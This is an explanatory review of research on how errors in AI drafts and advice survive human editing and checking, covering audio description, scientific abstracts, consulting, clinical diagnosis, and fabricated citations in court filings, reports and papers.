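Audio description is narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening in a video. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied how drafts affect this work in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* They recruited 30 people who had never written audio description. Each described five videos of about two minutes: one from scratch, two from weaker drafts and two from stronger drafts. GPT-4o wrote all the drafts. For the weaker ones, the researchers told it little more than to describe the scene. For the stronger ones, they also gave it professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

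On the easier videos, people took an average of 38 minutes when starting from scratch, 30 with a weaker draft and 14 with a stronger one. They deleted an average of 11.3 passages per video from the weaker drafts and 1.1 from the stronger ones.

Nearly all editors missed some errors in the stronger drafts. A draft for an origami lesson described a 45-degree turn of the paper where the video showed 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. A draft for a neuroscience lesson described a circle as being around the center of a neuron when it was around one section, and only two of 15 editors changed that sentence. But editors did correct a line that described a horizontal fold as diagonal, perhaps because that error is easier to see.

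These examples show that errors survived, but not that the drafts anchored the editors. An editor who never checked the angle would have left the same mistake. Nobody described these two videos from scratch, because the researchers limited that condition to two cooking videos to save time. Someone writing from scratch might also have got the angle wrong, or not mentioned it.

One of the cooking videos allows a better comparison. Both the weaker and the stronger draft left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, 14 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the stronger draft and one of the six who edited the weaker one. The difference between the weaker draft and no draft is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.004 by a standard test for small samples). However, the researchers chose this detail as an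 illustration, so it probably overstates the usual effect.

People with the weaker draft missed the baking powder even though they were making many other changes, so they weren't simply accepting the whole text. Do and colleagues suggest that all the correcting left them less able to notice what was missing. The draft could also have drawn their attention to what it mentioned. One participant preferred to work without a draft to avoid "bias for observation", and another found that the text interrupted watching the video.

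The clearest sign of anchoring is in the wording. One person editing the weaker draft description of a clip from the film *Tangled* added the useful detail that "the woman" was hiding behind a clothes hanger, but kept the draft's term for Rapunzel instead of using her name. This is only one example, and without descriptions of that clip written from scratch, it is hard to say how many people would have named her unprompted.

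### An index of who contributed what

Do and colleagues also measured how much of each finished description came from the AI. For every passage that the editor kept, changed or not, they calculated a retention score, R:

R = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Each part runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. Playback records whether the video pauses for the narration, and voice whether a person or a computer reads it. The text score is itself an average of similarity in wording (50%), meaning (40%) and style (10%), all measured by software. A deleted passage scores 0, and a new passage belongs entirely to the editor. The AI's share of the whole description is then:

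AI share = (sum of words × R for kept passages) / (words in kept, deleted and added passages)

In a hypothetical example, a draft has three 20-word passages. The editor leaves one alone, changes another so that its R is 0.7, deletes the third and adds a new 20-word passage. The AI's share is (20 × 1 + 20 × 0.7) ÷ 80, or 42.5%, and the editor's is 57.5%.

In the experiment, the AI's average share was 67% with the weaker drafts and 93% with the stronger ones. The editor's share rose with the time people spent (a correlation of 0.71), but a simple count of changed characters correlated with time almost as strongly (0.68). The researchers consulted experts when choosing the weights used to calculate the shares, and different weights would change the results.

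The index measures how much of the AI draft remains, not how many of its errors do, so a description that is 93% AI could contain all of the draft's errors or none of them. For example, changing "turn the paper 45 degrees" to "turn the paper 90 degrees" alters two of 25 characters. If the software scores the meaning and style as unchanged, R is about 0.98, and the editor gets credit for about 2% of a passage that would otherwise have misled the viewer. Deleting a harmless repetition gives the editor credit for the whole passage.

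It also does not measure anchoring, because it counts sentences as the AI's even if the editor might have written them anyway. To measure the draft's influence, researchers would have to compare the finished description with ones that people wrote from scratch or from a different draft.

### Scientific abstracts and translations

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave people different drafts of the same text, which is necessary for calculating the anchoring index. They had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each of 45 published computer science papers, using the paper's content. They then asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit three abstracts each, and told some of them whether a person or an AI had written the draft. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their version of an abstract. Editors who didn't know the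 source changed the human-written abstracts more than the AI ones, partly because they found the AI ones more readable.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 keystroke logs from this experiment and used software to score features of the writing before and after editing. GPT-4o's abstracts had better-built sentences and made it clearer who was doing what, while the human-written abstracts were better at connecting one idea to the next. These differences remained after people had made an average of 300 individual edits per abstract.

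The editors changed too much for acceptance of whole drafts to be the main explanation. If the team had calculated an anchoring index for these features, it would presumably have been above zero. But the editors may have seen nothing to fix. The human-written abstracts had already passed peer review, and Hazra and colleagues found that their own reviewers accepted edited abstracts of both kinds about equally often. The experiment measured style and had no group writing from scratch, so it doesn't show whether a false claim would have survived the same way.

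Among editors with at least a master's degree, those told that an AI had written the abstract did less restructuring as a share of their editing (down 16.1 percentage points) and more replacing of words and phrases (up 18.8 points). Replacing words and phrases is less likely than restructuring to correct a flawed argument. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the difference in editing to stigma against AI text.

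Translators dealt with machine-written drafts long before chatbots. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's translation instead of starting from the original. A review by Do and colleagues covers this research, including a 2013 experiment by Green, Heer and Manning. Good machine output reduces the translator's workload, but poor output can take more effort to correct than translating from scratch. Translators may also accept a flawed sentence, or change it only lightly, when they should have rewritten it. The amount of changed text is a poor guide to effort, because a small correction can take a lot of thought and a large one almost none.

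Translators have the original text to check against, so missing information is unlikely to be the main reason that flawed sentences remain. A more plausible explanation is that local edits take little effort. Machine translations from 2013 were often visibly clumsy, so these older findings may not apply to more fluent systems.

### A business case chosen to mislead

In analysis, people may take a conclusion from an AI and write every word of the report themselves. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the effect on conclusions in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the research, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants got 18 tasks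 that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product. Those with the AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had chosen because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. To solve it, the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% and 60.0% in the two groups that had GPT-4. MIT Sloan gives the average drop as 19 percentage points.

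As in Perry and colleagues' database task, comparison with a group that worked without AI sets lower and upper limits on the share of people the AI led to a wrong answer. Access to GPT-4 did this to between 14% and 29% of consultants in the better-performing AI group, and to between 24.5% and 40% in the other. These ranges do not allow for chance.

The percentages can't show whether this was anchoring. Some consultants may have copied GPT-4's conclusion without checking it. Others may have studied the spreadsheet and interviews themselves but given too much weight to whatever supported its answer. Some may have spent so long writing prompts that they had less time for the evidence. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing each consultant's answer with what GPT-4 had told them, and by randomly assigning consultants AI analyses with different wrong answers.

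The researchers also looked for a case on which AI would mislead consultants, so the 19-point drop does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. The working paper came out in September 2023, but the journal *Organization Science* did not publish it until March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026). A current model might solve the original case easily, so anyone repeating the experiment would first need to find another that it gets wrong.

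## Wrong AI advice in diagnoses and clinical decisions

Researchers study how AI advice affects diagnoses by comparing doctors' answers with and without it. They can't trace a wrong diagnosis to an AI by matching text, as they can with code, because a diagnosis may be only a word or two long. "Pneumonia" in a patient's record looks the same whether the doctor thought of it or took it from an AI.

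### Measuring the effect of advice

One way to measure the effect of wrong AI advice is to compare doctors' accuracy when they receive it with their accuracy on the same cases without advice. The cases have to be the same because those that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If doctors get 50% of cases right with wrong advice and 80% right across all cases without advice, part of the 30-point gap may be due to the wrong-advice cases being harder.

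Schemmer and colleagues used the other method, in which people answer before and after they see the advice. A switch is harmful if it goes from a right first diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, and helpful if it goes from a wrong first diagnosis to the AI's right one.

In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses 100 patients with an AI that is wrong about 20 of them. For those 20 patients, the results are:

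| Doctor's first diagnosis | Patients | Final diagnosis matches the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong in the same way as the AI | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong in a different way | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The doctor gives up 4 of 10 correct diagnoses, a harmful switching rate of 40%. The final diagnoses include 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes, a survival rate of 60%. But the doctor had already made 6 of those 12 mistakes before seeing the advice. In two more cases, the doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for another, which leaves accuracy unchanged but could change the treatment.

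The AI is right about the other 80 patients. The doctor's first diagnosis is right for 60 of them, and the doctor makes a helpful switch for eight of the remaining 20. Overall, the doctor goes from 70 right diagnoses to 74, despite the four harmful switches.

### Advice made wrong on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large early experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI help on the first two cases, an AI model's predictions on the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague on the last. Three of the six AI cases used a systematically biased model, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on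 patient safety. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction with image explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased model's explanations pointed to parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the condition. Jabbour and colleagues expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions, but the explanations made little difference. Without explanations, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

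The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison with the baseline. These effects are unlikely to explain why accuracy rose with one model and fell with the other. The clinicians were also younger than average and answered a web survey. A different kind of AI explanation might work better, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several kinds in radiology.

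A language model can write a full argument for a wrong diagnosis, which might be more convincing than a prediction alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of such advice that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources.

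Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration record, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

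These averages include the three cases in which both groups got unaltered advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those three, the overall score must have fallen by about 28 points in the cases with flawed advice. The fall was probably larger still among participants who read that advice, because reading it was optional and only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

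However, the trial had no group without AI. The 14-point gap is between physicians who got partly flawed advice and physicians who got sound advice, so it includes any help the control group got from ChatGPT. If physicians working alone would have scored 79%, for example, only about half of the gap would be harm from the planted errors. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

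Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general difficulty in judging advice. Experience offers only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers of mammograms.

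### An assistant that listens to the consultation

A doctor normally has to work out what to ask, and may see the AI's suggestions while doing so. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied this situation with 13 family doctors from Madrid, who held 260 spoken consultations in April and May 2025 with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

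In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. At least one author is affiliated with its maker, Medsys AI. The researchers told the doctors not to use any other diagnostic aids in either condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant is better than the reference sources doctors normally have.

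Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a statistically significant difference. The first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

The assistant also ran in consultations where doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the assistant visible (57%) and 19 of 47 with it hidden (40%). This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the confidence interval for the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points includes zero (−2.7 to 36.8).

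The doctors' answers matched 57% of the assistant's mistakes, but not all of these matches can be attributed to the assistant. At the rate in the group whose suggestions were hidden, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, leaving about eight that the assistant would account for.

The assistant seemed to help mainly in the hardest cases, while doctors did slightly worse with it on the easiest quarter. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well doctors had done without the assistant, then used the same results as the comparison. If a case looked hard because of a few unlucky consultations, doctors would seem to do better on it with the assistant even if the assistant did nothing. The real pattern is probably weaker, and they treat it as exploratory.

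### Good advice that doctors don't use well

Doctors can also benefit too little from an AI that is usually right. Economist Alex Moehring and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists predictions from a model trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The model alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, Moehring says in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). Yet on average, seeing its predictions had no effect on their accuracy.

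The radiologists' assessments moved towards the model's predictions. Confident predictions, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, made them more accurate, but uncertain ones made them less accurate than they would have been with no prediction.

Moehring compares the radiologists with someone who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. By that standard, they gave the model's predictions too little weight, which he calls AI neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions were based on the same X-rays they were reading.

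Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the scan and raises the chance to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI also gives 60% because of the same shadow, so its prediction adds no information. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds, gets 2.25 to 1, and raises her estimate to 69%, which might be enough for her to start treatment. If she and the AI had both said 95%, the same mistake would raise her estimate to 99.7%, which would probably not change her decision. Double counting can therefore matter most when the AI is uncertain.

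This was a classification model, but something similar may have happened with GPT-4, a language model. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. According to Sánchez, the researchers suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test this.

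### The break-even error rate

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Let B be the rise in accuracy when the advice is right, H the fall in accuracy when it is wrong, and e the AI's error rate:

net effect = (1 − e) × B − e × H

The net effect is zero when:

e = B / (B + H)

The AI improves average accuracy if its error rate is below this break-even point, and reduces it if the rate is above.

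The raw counts from Cusacovich and colleagues' experiment give rough values for B and H. The table below shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis was right. It assumes that when the assistant's suggestion was right, the doctor's diagnosis was right if it matched the suggestion and wrong otherwise.

| | Assistant hidden | Assistant visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | +17.6 points |
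| Suggestion wrong | 14 of 47 (29.8%) | 6 of 51 (11.8%) | −18.0 points |

The break-even error rate is 17.6 ÷ (17.6 + 18.0), or about 49%. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%), which works out to a net gain of about 4 points. If the suggestion were wrong 10% of the time, the net gain would be about 14 points. If it were wrong 60% of the time, there would be a net loss of about 4 points.

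The comparison has to use similar cases. In the table, doctors who couldn't see the assistant were right in 30% of the cases where its suggestion was wrong, but in 51% of all their consultations. Comparing the 11.8% with the 51% would put the harm at 39 percentage points instead of 18.

The break-even point is very uncertain because there were so few consultations. A rough 95% interval, which ignores that each doctor handled 20 cases, runs from about 20% to 79%. If the standard model's predictions count as right and the biased model's as wrong, Jabbour and colleagues' figures give a break-even point of 20% for predictions without explanations and 33% for predictions with them.

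The formula also treats B and H as fixed. If an AI's error rate fell, doctors might follow its advice more readily, which would increase both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. The break-even point could then move either way.

Finally, the formula gives every diagnosis the same weight. A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis of a blood clot in the lung may do far more harm than another doctor prevents by correctly diagnosing a strained muscle. If losing a correct diagnosis did three times as much harm as gaining one did good, H would be multiplied by three and the break-even point in the Madrid experiment would fall to about 25%. The assistant was wrong 38% of the time, so it would then do more harm than good.

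### Findings that the AI misses

Some AI tools mark suspicious areas on a scan, and a reader may overlook a cancer because the tool did not mark it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten National Health Service breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without marks from an AI tool. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

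Most readers could therefore find most of these cancers on their own, but when the AI failed to mark one, readers using it often missed it too. Eye tracking showed that their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This suggests that the missing marks affected how readers searched the image as well as how they judged what they saw.

A wrong mark at least shows the reader which area to check, but to make sure the AI has missed nothing, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without AI. That takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so it doesn't show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

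### From written cases to patients

A written case has a known answer and ends when the doctor gives a diagnosis. With a real patient, a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may discover the mistake when a test comes back or the treatment fails. But the wrong diagnosis may also stop the doctor from ordering the test that would have revealed it. The same drop in accuracy could therefore lead to a short delay or a death. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors had to gather information by asking questions, but they could not order scans or laboratory tests, or see how the patient did later.

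*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives an older example of software errors affecting treatment. Clinicians accepted heart-tracing software's false readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent blood clots. However, such software is very different from a current language model.

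Breast screening provides much better evidence about overall results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, because detection figures don't include cancers that both the AI and the reader missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so AI support was no worse within the trial's margin. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them. If so, the extra cancers found with AI were enough to prevent an overall rise in missed cancers. The trial did not measure whether fewer women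 died of breast cancer.

AI also helped in colonoscopy, where it marks possible growths during the procedure. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. Sánchez suggests that AI has done better in these tasks than in open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial in the review tested this explanation.

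Other tools reached patients without such trials. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff saw alerts for one patient at a time, so they could not easily judge the model's overall accuracy. The evaluation did not measure how many of the model's errors staff caught.

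Daniel Sokol reported in a September 2026 opinion article, cited by Sánchez, that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. A claim does not establish that the AI gave wrong advice or that the doctor followed it. Even if both are true, the doctor might have made the same diagnosis without the AI, and the patient's record may contain only the final diagnosis.

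## AI errors in court filings, reports and papers

A fabricated reference, meaning a citation of a work that does not exist, is stronger evidence of AI use than a wrong diagnosis is. Language models can produce a plausible title, author and year without looking anything up, whereas people usually cite something they have at least seen mentioned. Anyone can check whether a book or court decision exists, even without access to the author's drafts. Researchers can therefore use fabricated references to find AI errors that remained in real work after whatever checking the lawyers, consultants or scientists did.

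### How strongly a fake reference points to AI

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked (60%) were made up. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. A person could invent 18 such references, but finding real ones would normally take less work.

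A single odd reference is much weaker evidence. People misspell names and get years wrong, and according to CIDRAP about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No article has that title, but one on the same subject has a longer title, so the author probably just shortened it.

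People can also copy a fake reference from somewhere else. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) argues that AI has amplified an older weakness in scholarly publishing, and that AI tools that search the web can pick up fake references already there. Some fakes may be deliberate, since paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, have their own reasons to invent sources.

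Suppose that before language models, 10 in every 1,000 references matched no known work, and 14 do now. Even if AI accounts for the whole increase, an unmatched reference picked at random has only a 4 in 14 chance (29%) of being an AI error. Researchers must rule out misprints and obscure sources before blaming AI for any particular reference.

### Counting court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the best-known record of AI errors in court filings in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on false content generated by AI, usually fake citations. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls a judgement call. Each entry is a legal decision, so a filing with ten fake citations normally counts once, and a filing that no judge commented on doesn't count.

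The database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the number of cases from each country is a poor measure of how common the problem is there.

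Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises a commercial analysis of 3,609 documented errors. About 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

Most entries in the database don't name the AI tool. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Of these, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Some courts presumably inferred that a lawyer had used AI because the citations were fake. That inference is often reasonable, but it means the database can't independently show how often fake citations come from AI.

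Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a list of UK cases called *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He warns that its 100 entries include suspected and disputed errors, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%. As Lee points out, these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each had prepared with AI.

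### From ChatGPT to the judge

The first high-profile case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. According to Charlotin's summary of the decision, lawyers for a man suing an airline over a personal injury needed to oppose a motion to dismiss his claim. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. ChatGPT supplied at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations and citations to other cases.

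The obvious check was to look up each case before filing, but the gap in the subscription that had led the lawyers to ChatGPT also made its answers harder to check. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, later held two attorneys and their firm responsible for failing as gatekeepers, so a second lawyer had not stopped the fake cases either. The cases became propagated errors when the lawyers filed the brief, even though the court eventually caught them.

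Opposing counsel and the court then challenged the citations, which gave the attorneys another chance to check them. The attorneys stood by the cases and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which contained more bogus citations. The attorneys could have checked the cases independently by getting copies from a court or a legal database, but they went back to ChatGPT, the source of the original mistake.

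Castel fined the attorneys and the firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the citations as well as filing them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

AI errors still reach court filings, although ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then and many lawyers now use products built for legal research. In *Farris*, an appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers, according to Vaquill.

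### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, Deloitte completed a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report attributed more than a dozen fabricated points to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The Australian Financial Review then asked Deloitte about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong, including two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. Paoli (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

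In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, a Deloitte tool that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, after finishing the review itself. They gave the AI the full list of sources and their draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the right style. They also asked it to shorten a summary of a federal court case. That step could have produced the false quotation, but Deloitte doesn't connect the two in the letter.

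Deloitte's investigation confirmed that the AI tools had produced errors in footnotes and the reference list, and a further review found more inaccurate output. The evidence that AI caused the errors is stronger here than in most court cases, because the firm knew which tools its staff had used and what they had entered. The case also shows that a model can introduce errors during a seemingly clerical task. Someone who asks a model to help with formatting may not think to check whether the footnotes still refer to real books.

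According to the letter, staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", so it is unclear how thorough the review was. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that the firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its A$439,000 contract.

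### Auditing scientific papers

Courts and journalists come across errors one at a time, but researchers can check the references in every paper from a conference or a large database, including papers nobody has complained about.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses an audit of NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, by the AI-detection company GPTZero. GPTZero ran software on most of the accepted papers to flag references it could not find online or in academic databases. Its staff then checked each flagged reference and judged 100 to be probable fabrications. Every affected paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it published the full list, so others can check it.

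*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Software compared each reference's title with a database, allowing for small differences, and the researchers searched by hand for any that had no match. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not identify the work.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) similarly audited research on computing education. Most suspicious references were valid variants or ordinary mistakes. The researchers confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them at one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026.

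Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. Software compared the title in each reference with the title of the article that had that number. The researchers then used a language model to screen out formatting differences, searched four databases for the remaining titles, and counted a reference as fabricated if no database contained its title. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91% in a sample that three reviewers checked, so about 9% of the references it called fabricated probably weren't.

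| Audit | Who made the final check | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero's audit, NeurIPS 2025 | Company staff | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) |
| *HalluCitation Matters*, 2024–2025 | Researchers | About 300 of 17,842 (1.7%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations*, SIGCSE TS 2026 | Researchers | 2.3% |
| Topaz and colleagues, 2023 | Software | 1 in 2,828 (0.04%) |
| Topaz and colleagues, first seven weeks of 2026 | Software | 1 in 277 (0.4%) |

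Biomedical researchers may cite more carefully than computer scientists, but the methods could also explain the gap. A fabricated work has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch one mainly when it carried another article's identifier. They excluded the 23% of references with no identifier and did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

### Estimating the excess

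Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references AI had fabricated without judging each one individually. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers, first in two large academic databases. They then removed sources that weren't academic works, repaired titles that software had extracted badly, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. The share that still had no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers counted the increase above the earlier level as AI fabrications.

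The earlier years serve as a comparison group, but not a randomized one, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate. Topaz and colleagues say paper mills and changes in journal indexing may have contributed to the rise in their own count. However, Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and individual papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports their interpretation.

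By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.39% on arXiv, a site for papers not yet published in journals, and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for 2025, assuming that the trend to August continued. They estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in over three years. The true number is uncertain, but Topaz and colleagues' count is probably far too low because it covered only references with an identifier.

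The fake references were spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors took a mix of real and invented references from an AI and didn't look up each one.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not routinely audit reference lists. They then traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The second figure excludes papers that journals rejected, perhaps because a reviewer had noticed the fakes. Neither figure covers every fake reference the AI produced, because authors had already removed some before submitting.

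A fake can stay in a published paper even after someone finds it. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### The missing denominator

A rising number of court cases might suggest that AI tools are getting worse or that lawyers are checking less. But the number also depends on how many people use AI:

recorded cases = F × r × d

F is the number of AI-assisted filings, r is the share of them that contain a fabricated citation, and d is the share of those that end up in the database. These figures are invented:

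| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 200 | 160 |

Recorded cases double in the second year because use grows fourfold while the error rate halves. In the third year, recorded cases fall even though the error rate stays the same and twice as many filings contain a fake citation. Judges might have become so used to fake citations that they no longer mention them in their decisions.

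The real count fell during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. According to Robert, he mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he may well be right. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, though in July 2025 he suspected there were many more than he had found. Neither point can be settled from the database without F and d.

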